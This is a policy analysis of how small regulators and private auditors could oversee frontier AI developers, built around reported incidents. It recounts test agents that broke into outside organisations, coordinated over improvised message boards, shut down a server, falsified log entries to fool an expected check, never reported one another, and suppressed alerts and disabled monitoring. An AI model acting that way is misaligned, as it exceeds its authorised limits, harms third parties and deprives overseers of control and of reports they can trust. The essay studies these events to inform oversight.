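| 19–20 July | broke further into OpenAI's own systems | got an alert, linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

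Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its connection to the break-in, though Hugging Face had also found traces that pointed to OpenAI. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, so governments knew by then at the latest.

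The first two of the four steps of enforcement more or less happened inside OpenAI, but information about the problem then failed to reach people who understood it and could act on it. Staff saw signs of the problem in late May, on 27 June and again on 5 July, when they found that agents had taken over the server and shut it down. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't realise that the agents were communicating or why it mattered, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days later.

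OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves the problem. An automatic pause makes sense after the mistake of 27 June, because staff would have to justify continuing a test rather than stopping it.

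### What METR and Redwood could examine

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR researchers and Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, visit its premises. It originally planned to give them two days there. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August.

The extra visits gave the investigators a much more complete set of evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. If they had stopped after two days, they would have had to rely on that selection. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, including those of nearly every agent that had used the main message board. To check how complete the dataset was, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that agents in the dataset were responsible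 for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Any auditor could use this method to check whether a developer has handed over everything relevant.

The investigators could not read all this material themselves. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one draft and invented differences between two datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators caught these errors but expected that they had missed others, and they couldn't rule out that the model had deceived them.

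OpenAI also limited what the investigators could ask. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. Fortune (2026) reports that the review covered 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt writes that OpenAI set the start at 26 June, but nearly everything the team read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement left out the events of May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned fixes. The investigators therefore had no mandate to ask whether OpenAI should have restarted the tests on 7 July, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know.

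How the behaviour arose in training was also outside the investigators' scope, but OpenAI's own report contains an important clue. The research agents had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open, so they may have learned then that such methods work. If so, a stronger sandbox would fix only part of the problem. The investigators could not test this idea by querying the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

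OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators also disclosed, more openly than evaluators usually do, that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

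Even with these limits, the investigators found that agents had falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI would check how they had solved their tasks, and they were trying to fool that check. The falsified entries were small experiments and easy to spot. But inspectors and auditors depend heavily on logs, so they will have to ask which logs a model could have altered.

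The investigators also found between three and six cases in the transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, according to Redwood Research's copy of the report. None of the agents did, so a developer relying on its agents to report each other would have received no reports.

### The Medicare data portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI model under evaluation obtained non-public Australian Medicare statistics through a public reporting page. OpenAI says it reached no personal health records. The company discovered the access in mid-August, during the review of past activity that followed the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which compiles press reports and OpenAI's account, counts 84 days from the breach to the email.

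Nobody knew about the breach for roughly eight weeks, and only OpenAI knew for about four weeks after that. The Australian government then lost some time. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency read the email on 11 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

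These delays need different remedies. Better monitoring could have shortened the eight weeks. A legal duty to tell victims within 72 hours of discovering a breach would have cut the next four weeks to three days. An Australian office with staff to receive incident reports from AI companies would have shortened the last 12 days. A country with a strict notification law can still react slowly if nobody competent receives the reports.

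OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. That is a fair reason to delay a public statement, but a poor reason to delay telling the victim, who can repair its website and check its own logs. Kwon accepted this and said OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. He also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

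California's SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report either case, because nobody died or was injured. The state could argue that the falsified transcripts fall under the law's rule on models that deceive their developer, but it would have to show that trying to fool a check that didn't exist, during a test, raised the risk of a catastrophe. Even if SB 53 had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have reported it to a California office, not to Australia.

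### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, attacked real organisations during tests. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests". Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. The breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April, so the disclosure could have come nearly four months after the first evaluation. Anthropic may have looked for such cases because of what had happened at OpenAI, although the timing could be a coincidence.

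In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. Greenblatt cites it to show that agents at companies other than OpenAI had also improvised message boards. AISI could at least warn the public, which its American counterpart, CAISI, could not have done because it was banned from publishing its assessments.

Before the Hugging Face attack became public, METR had published a report documenting dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. A standard log would help a small regulator because officials could compare companies without first searching each one's raw data.

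### How governments responded

In August, a coalition of 15 US states demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the agents were running in internal tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the activity. The distinction matters because rules that apply only to models on the market would not cover that model.

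California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company a month later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI answered subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But OpenAI did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

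OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Its spokesperson told CBS News that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

If the state's description is accurate, three invited researchers saw far more than an attorney general with subpoenas. Within 18 days of their agreement with OpenAI, the researchers had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, probably partly because they had accepted OpenAI's terms and could not sue it. A company's lawyers are much more careful with documents that may become evidence in court. So a legal power to demand records doesn't guarantee better information than an invitation, at least until a judge enforces the demand. But the invitation covered only the questions OpenAI had agreed to.

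The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI Group, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, about the value of the free credits that the outside investigators used. A court could count many more violations, for instance by treating misleading statements to different users separately. Even so, OpenAI probably has more to lose from the court order the state is seeking and from the state's demand that it surrender any profits from unlawful conduct.

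Reuters reported on 30 September that an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, had confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation covers the whole industry, so the FTC can compare companies, which is hard to do through California's suit against one of them. There is no public record of a formal EU investigation into the Hugging Face attack, only of the AI Office's general information requests in August.

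The Australian inquiry got some useful answers in a single day of hearings, with much less technical expertise than a full investigation would need. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. Australia is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

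OpenAI also disclosed that it is spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, using around 7,000 specialised chips. CAISI's $15 million budget for the year would pay for at most 30 days of this. A government office therefore can't expect to repeat such a search, but it could check samples or make the developer pay someone else to check them.

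### The release that OpenAI called off

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because of the results of internal tests. In those tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

This is how a safety framework should work. Unlike Tarn, OpenAI ran the tests and accepted a delay because of the results. The decision is some evidence that developers won't always put a launch first. It also shows that the people with the best access to a model, usually the developer's own staff, can stop a release faster than any outside procedure could.

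But OpenAI made this decision after a summer of damaging incidents, with the Australian breach in the news and several authorities asking questions. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have done the same in April. The test also came when someone had to decide whether to release the model. No such decision was due before the Hugging Face attack, because the agents did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. Developers need a similar decision point before they start a dangerous test and before they restart one that went wrong.

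### Would an outsider have found these incidents sooner?

The answers in this table are judgements based on the assumption that an inspector examines selected models for a few weeks at a time, an auditor visits every six months with full access to records, and an embedded evaluator sees the developer's internal incident reports every day.

| Incident | Government inspector | Six-monthly auditor | Embedded evaluator |
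|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | probably not | probably not | probably, by 5 July |
| Medicare: the breach | very unlikely | very unlikely | probably not |
| Medicare: OpenAI's delay in telling Australia | probably not | probably not | probably |
| Anthropic's three breaches | probably not | perhaps | probably |

An inspector who chose models by their release dates would never have looked at OpenAI's research model. OpenAI's staff first saw signs of the problem around 26 May, 46 days before the break-in began on 11 July. An auditor who visited on one random day in every 182 would have had about a 25% chance (46 ÷ 182) of coming during that period. If she then had an even chance of hearing about the notes and understanding them, her overall chance of discovering the problem in time would have been about one in eight.

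The embedded evaluator does much better, because she would probably have heard about the alert on 27 June and almost certainly about the server OpenAI took offline on 5 July. But OpenAI's own responders knew about both. To prevent the attack, the evaluator would have had to notice a danger they missed and persuade someone to delay the restart. An experienced evaluator might have done so, since METR had been collecting similar incidents from several companies. If the managers had disagreed, she would have needed the right to delay the restart herself or permission to call a regulator. Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to admit embedded evaluators don't guarantee either.

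OpenAI overlooked the Medicare breach for about two months, and one evaluator reading a small share of its logs would probably have overlooked it too. She could have helped more in August, when OpenAI had found the breach but still hadn't told Australia. If she had known that, she could easily have argued for telling Australia, even without special knowledge of AI.

Auditors would have the best chance of catching the fault in the Anthropic case, because it was in how the tests were set up. If the wrong settings stayed in place from April until July, they lasted more than half of a six-month audit cycle. Checking whether a test environment can reach real companies is also easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. A government institute published the British incident report, so outsiders had already done the auditors' job in that case.

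The auditor would have been more likely to find a problem at OpenAI too if she had looked for bad procedures instead of incidents. The break-in lasted about two and a half days, but the conditions that allowed it lasted for weeks. On a visit in March, for example, she could have asked who was allowed to stop a test and what would oblige them to do it. A large accounting firm could have reported a vague answer as a finding. She couldn't have predicted the attack, but after such a finding OpenAI might have had a clear rule in place when the alert came on 27 June.

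### What about the incidents that nobody found?

All these judgements rest on incidents that became public, which may be unusual. Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect an intrusion and publish an account of it. The Medicare breach became known because another incident had led OpenAI to search its records. A less noticeable breach of a small company, by a developer that never searched its records, would appear in none of these timelines. An embedded evaluator that does well on incidents that set off alarms might still do badly on those that don't.

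The objection is strong, and some of the evidence strengthens it. According to the state's complaint, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If the monitoring system makes the same mistakes as the model it monitors, the incidents it misses won't be a random sample and may include some of the more worrying ones.

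A regulator could at least estimate how many incidents victims miss by asking the 100 or so organisations that OpenAI has contacted whether they had noticed anything before OpenAI told them. If five had, then about 5% of victims notice on their own, and each incident reported by a victim would stand for roughly 20 in total at a developer that doesn't search its records. The estimate would be rough because the organisations differ and OpenAI has surely not found every case. But two or three officials could do the survey in a few weeks, and the result would show how far to trust a developer that reports no incidents.

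Comparing developers by their reported incidents would be a mistake for the same reason. OpenAI's count of more than 80 partly reflects how hard it has been looking since July, and a competitor that did not search might report none. OpenAI therefore has a point when it complains of being singled out, even if the state's allegations turn out to be true. If regulators punish the company that reports the most incidents, other developers will learn not to look for them. Regulators would do better to penalise developers for failing to search, or for finding a breach and waiting four weeks to tell the victim.

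## Can a small regulator make auditors do the work it cannot?

Private auditors can do most of the examining for a small regulator, but only if the regulator checks some of their work and acts on most of what they report. By a rough estimate based on invented numbers, the state would need about 60 people to run such a system for eight frontier developers, and more than twice as many to do all the examining itself.

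### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. In banking, for example, a government might set a minimum level of access to credit for consumers. Private regulators would turn such goals into technical requirements and sell their services to the companies they regulate. An earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), suggests that private regulators might also develop risk-assessment tools, complaint procedures and hardware.

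Officials would need to know what results they want, but not the best way to test a model. Private regulators could pay market salaries, and one that invented a cheaper test could win more clients.

The main objection is that companies will choose whichever private regulator is most lenient. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators wouldn't compete on how well they achieve public goals, because each would have to show that it meets the government's targets to keep its licence. They would compete on price and convenience instead.

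Their reply depends on the government being able to measure the results, and even then competition can make auditors lenient. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions. In 2013 Victor Bennett and colleagues studied about 28 million of these tests and found that garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient. Exhaust fumes are much easier to measure than the risk of a rare AI catastrophe, so an AI regulator can't wait for results. It has to check the auditors' work directly and find out how many faults they miss or hide.

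*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should reward private regulators. The model assumes that the government can make every AI company use a private regulator. In the model, paying these regulators only for the violations they catch is a poor incentive, because companies adjust their behaviour to the regulators' effort, which gives the regulators less reason to develop better tests. The paper recommends rewarding private regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. To apply that rule, the government needs people who can tell what a private regulator should have caught.

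The Trump administration has considered a different arrangement, a self-regulatory organization for companies that make the most advanced models. Officials circulated a draft order to create one, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The US securities industry has the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which its member firms pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. A single body for AI could pay industry salaries, and developers couldn't shop for a lenient auditor. However, it would have only a handful of large members and might struggle to punish any of them.

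### What auditors add to deterrence

Tarn, the hypothetical developer, gains €2 billion by skipping its biology test. It will be deterred only if p, the chance that it is caught and penalised, exceeds 0.34. If every developer must have an auditor, the chance of examination rises to 1.0. Suppose the auditor has a 0.6 chance of detecting the skipped test but, having detected it, only a 0.5 chance of reporting it truthfully, because Tarn chooses and pays her. The regulator acts on 80% of the reports it receives.

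| Invented case | Examination | Detection | Truthful reporting | Action | p | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn chooses and pays the auditor | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 | no |
| Reformed audits with back-checks | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 | yes |
| Reformed audits, but the regulator is too small | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.11 | no |

The rise in truthful reporting from 0.5 to 0.9 means 80% fewer false reports, about what the reforms in Gujarat achieved. At 0.5, the regulator couldn't deter Tarn even by acting on every report, because p would reach only 0.30. At 0.9, the regulator still has to act on at least 63% of the reports to deter Tarn.

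A regulator that can handle only a few cases may gain nothing from more honest auditors. Suppose developers commit 20 serious violations in a year and the regulator can bring three cases. Auditors report six violations at the lower rate of truthful reporting and about 11 at the higher rate. Either way, the regulator penalises three, so p is 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15, and the extra reports only add to its backlog.

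If there were only five violations, auditors would report about three and the same regulator could deal with them, so p would be 0.43. A small office can therefore be a credible threat while most developers obey the rules, but not once many break them at the same time. It can partly make up for this by announcing which violations it will pursue first, such as skipped weapons tests, so that p stays high for those. It can also get help from government lawyers elsewhere. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

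### What the state has to do itself

The state has to set the standard, because an auditor who sets her own can attract clients with a low one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that wants to become an independent verification organization (IVO) would submit a plan with its own benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary for AI Security would then have to find that "every element" of the plan is adequate, in the words of the US House text. Someone in that office would need to be able to tell whether a proposed biology test is too easy.

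The regulator's work would also continue after an IVO gets its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete, so officials would have to keep up with the technology themselves. Panels of outside experts could advise on these decisions.

The state has to control back-checks because auditors shouldn't choose who checks them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But a licensed IVO would do that assessment, and the bill doesn't require it to be a different IVO from the one being checked. With only four IVOs, each might also go easy on a competitor that could be checking it the next year. Officials could see the unredacted report and the material behind it, but the bill gives them no express right to test the model. Congress should add that right and require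 a different team for every back-check.

A regulator can deter false findings with fairly few back-checks. In the earlier example, an audit firm with four clients is better off reporting honestly if the chance of exposure is above 12.5%. If repeating the work exposes a false finding 60% of the time, the regulator has to repeat about a fifth of the audit work (0.125 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.21), and the auditor mustn't be able to predict which fifth.

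Back-checks can also measure how much honest auditors miss. Suppose an auditor finds eight faults in a model. A second team, working separately, finds six, four of which the auditor also found. She therefore probably finds about two-thirds of all faults, and the model probably has about 12 (8 × 6 ÷ 4). Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same faults, which is likely for a dangerous ability that a model conceals.

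The state also has to settle disputes. If an IVO calls a filter inadequate and Tarn's engineers disagree, a second IVO can give an opinion, but that IVO may want Tarn as a client. Only a public authority should order a developer to stop selling or using a model, because courts and voters can hold it accountable for the damage a mistaken order causes.

### How many people would this take?

Suppose four audit firms cover eight developers, with ten auditors working full time on each developer, or 80 in total. Everyone works 44 weeks a year.

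| Task | Assumption | State employees |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | two people each for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control | 6 |
| Licensing | one person for each audit firm | 4 |
| Reading audit and incident reports | 100 a year, about two weeks each | 5 |
| Back-checks | repeating a fifth of the auditors' work | 16 |
| Disputes and penalties | three contested cases a year, 150 person-weeks each | 10 |
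| Emergency orders | a team that can assess an urgent report on any day | 5 |
| Total | | 46 |

Managers, security staff and computing support might add a quarter, for a total of about 58. If the state employed all 80 examiners itself, it wouldn't need to license or back-check anyone, but it would need about 106 people plus support, or roughly 130 in all. That is a little below the 150 or more that the AI researcher Théophile Touzet thinks the EU's AI Office will probably need.

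The estimate depends most on the number of legal disputes. With ten contested cases a year instead of three, the total before support staff would rise from 46 to 70. Paying universities or national laboratories to do the back-checks would cut the total to about 30, though officials would still have to choose what to repeat and judge the results.

Private audits therefore reduce the number of people the government has to hire, but not the number the work requires. The 58 officials and 80 auditors make 138, slightly more than if the government did everything. The advantage is that audit firms can pay more than the civil service.

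### Who should pay for the regulator?

If each of the 58 employees costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, and back-checks need $8 million of computing power, the office would cost about $31 million a year. That is twice the current budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre. But it is less than a third of the $100 million a year that the draft Great American AI Act would authorise for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, and could cut the office's budget if it disliked one of the office's decisions.

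The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to pay pro rata shares of "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the law. A developer that doesn't pay can't legally operate a frontier model in the state. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

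The department already bills the cryptocurrency companies it supervises this way, four times a year on estimated costs and once more to settle the difference, Dodd Frank Update reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also recovers most of its budget from the companies it oversees.

Fees are safest when the industry can't bargain over them. The US Food and Drug Administration negotiates with drug companies every five years over their fees and its review deadlines, which gives the companies some influence over how the agency works. A fee formula set in law gives them less. The FRONTIER Act would also charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Licensing and supervising auditors would depend on money from Congress.

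How officials divide the cost also affects competition. If eight developers shared the $31 million equally, each would pay about $3.9 million. That is 0.013% of revenue for a company with $30 billion a year, but almost 0.8% for one with $500 million. If the eight had combined revenue of $200 billion and paid in proportion to it, the smaller company would owe about $78,000.

### Where to find the staff

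A regulator funded by a levy still has to find staff. In September 2026, New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will implement the RAISE Act, announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, existing department staff were already working on the law, and the state promised more hires within weeks or months. An office with one dedicated employee three months before its law takes effect would struggle to supervise auditors, though New York's law doesn't require outside audits.

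Higher pay is the simplest remedy. Perhaps 28 of the 46 state employees in the estimate would need to be able to test a frontier model themselves. Raising their salaries by $300,000 each would cost $8.4 million a year, about what OpenAI spends in 17 days searching its records for past incidents. Congress has allowed this kind of pay before by putting the accounting regulator, the PCAOB, outside the civil service, and the board's chair has earned more than $670,000 a year. Such salaries would still be below developers' best offers, but the government doesn't need to hire everyone who gets one.

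Secondments could fill gaps more quickly. A US law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits for up to two years, extendable by two more. Borrowing from a developer would be riskier. An engineer from Tarn would know where the company keeps its test logs, but she would also expect to return there. She could help write technical standards without taking part in cases against Tarn or its competitors.

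New York is also turning to outside experts. A new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A university centre like this would be well placed to do back-checks. But a centre that depends on gifts will eventually need more, so it should refuse money from any developer whose framework it reviews.

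AI tools could make a small staff much more productive, especially at reading logs. The obvious tools are the developers' own models, but the regulator would then be relying on a company's model to check that company. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used an OpenAI model to read transcripts of OpenAI's agents, and it made serious mistakes. A regulator could use another company's model, but that would send Tarn's secrets to a competitor. An openly available model running on the regulator's own computers would avoid both problems, though it would probably be less capable.

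Officials can measure how much any model they use misses by hiding, say, 50 altered entries among Tarn's logs and counting how many it flags. If it flags 40, it misses about 20% of faults of that kind. Adding a second model with the same miss rate would reduce the misses to 4% if the two made their mistakes independently, but models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. People should therefore still read a random sample of the logs that no model flagged.

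### The dispute in Congress

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government itself to examine AI models. His American AI Security Act, introduced with Republican Mike Lawler, would give the job to the National Security Agency (NSA). At the bill's announcement in September, he said the aim was to deploy AI safely "with warning signs flashing red", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. He has also said that third-party audits alone aren't enough, according to amuse on X.

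His strongest point is that some of what governments know about weapons is secret, and an auditor who doesn't know it may not recognise a dangerous answer. Private auditors would need security clearances to learn it, and clearances take time.

But the bill's reviews would need a lot of staff. Suppose ten developers release models in the same month and each review takes ten people 30 days. The NSA would need 100 reviewers, or 50 if it used the bill's 30-day extension to do half the reviews in the second month. With fewer, some models would go on sale unreviewed. As MeriTalk describes the bill, the NSA would also review models only before a release, so it wouldn't have examined the research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

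The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and relies on a licensed market instead. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to write a fixed set of tests. It wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". That kind of accountability is slow because catastrophes are rare, which is why back-checks matter so much. Fathom also asked for a change that would give the government more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

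That change could make deterrence much easier. If officials could hold a release until Tarn had run its biology test, then catching Tarn beforehand would deprive it of the €2 billion gain. Tarn would keep the gain G only if nobody caught it, and would otherwise pay the fine F. Skipping the test would no longer pay if

p × F > (1 − p) × G

With a hold and the EU's maximum fine of €0.9 billion, p has to exceed 2 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 0.69, well above the 0.43 that reformed audits achieve in the example. Without the hold, the fine would not be enough at any value of p. If Tarn also risked a stop order costing €5 billion, the threshold with a hold would fall to 2 ÷ 7.9 ≈ 0.25. The fines in the FRONTIER Act are so much smaller that, without a stop order, a hold and a fine would deter Tarn only if p were close to 1. Even if Tarn were not deterred, the hold would keep some untested models off the market.

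The two sides' proposals would work well together. NSA staff could do the tests that require secret information, and licensed auditors could examine records, safeguards and internal use. If either found a critical fault, a public official would have the power to briefly hold the release. The NSA would need far fewer reviewers, and auditors would have a government office able to act on their findings before an emergency.

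Lau and colleagues write that Congress may take up the question again in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Gottheimer and Lori Trahan, who is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, are both Democrats, so their party will have to decide how much examining to leave to private firms. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined package could reach the House floor in December. It also quotes Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, saying that both large developers and safety advocates already support outside audits.

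### Would regulators and auditors compete for the same people?

Regulators and auditors would compete for the same people, at least at first. Someone who can design a good test for dangerous biological knowledge in an AI model is as useful to an audit firm as to the government, and developers can pay more than either. If regulators raise salaries before more people have trained for this work, some of their new staff will come from the auditors they are supposed to supervise.

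Moving specialists from auditors to the regulator can sometimes strengthen deterrence. Suppose auditors detect 60% of violations and report 90% of those truthfully, but an understaffed regulator acts on only 40% of the reports. Then p, the chance that a violation leads to action, is about 0.22, too low to deter Tarn. If several specialists move to the regulator, detection might fall to 50% while action rises to 80%, which would raise p to 0.36, just above the threshold. Specialists do the most good where the system is weakest, which may well be in government.

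The two kinds of work also need somewhat different people. Officials who read reports and bring cases need to judge evidence, and an experienced investigator from banking or drug regulation could learn much of what she needs to know about AI. Governments could train more people for both kinds of work by paying for trainees to spend a year with an audit firm and a year with the regulator. These placements would need strict rules about confidential information, especially advance knowledge of back-checks.

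### Do compulsory audits favour the largest developers?

A shortage of auditors could hurt new companies more than established ones. amuse on X argues that a company with $5 billion in revenue can afford to wait and keep a scarce auditor on retainer, while a laboratory of 12 engineers can't. But the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require a laboratory that small to have an audit, because even the lighter compliance audit applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If that audit cost $2 million, it would add 0.6% to the annual spending of a developer at the threshold, which averages $333 million.

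Waiting for an auditor could cost a company more than the audit itself. A company that grows past the bill's threshold would normally have 90 days to hire a compliance auditor. If every auditor refused new clients for nine months, the company could be in violation for about 180 days and face a penalty of up to $180 million. A court probably wouldn't impose that much, and signing a contract for a later audit might be enough to comply. But the bill makes no exception for a shortage of auditors, and a growing company would have trouble raising money with that risk in its accounts.

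The shortage wouldn't normally delay a launch, because the FRONTIER Act doesn't require an audit before each release. A pre-release hold could cause delays if the regulator used it whenever an audit was unfinished, so it should apply only when an auditor or official has found a critical fault. Gottheimer's bill can delay the release of any covered model, but its time limit stops a queue at the NSA from blocking the release for longer than 60 days.

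After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, small listed companies complained that the fixed costs of outside audits of their financial controls were proportionally far higher for them than for large companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest from the audits. Exempting small companies works less well in AI, because a small company can train a dangerous model.

Some of the disadvantage is avoidable. If officials assign auditors, a large developer can't reserve the best ones with a retainer, and a new company gets an equal place in the queue. amuse on X wants Congress to make waiting times public and build up the supply of assessors before the duty begins. The regulator could also extend the deadline for any developer that asked for an auditor and couldn't get one. Meanwhile, its back-check team could do a short review of the riskiest tests.
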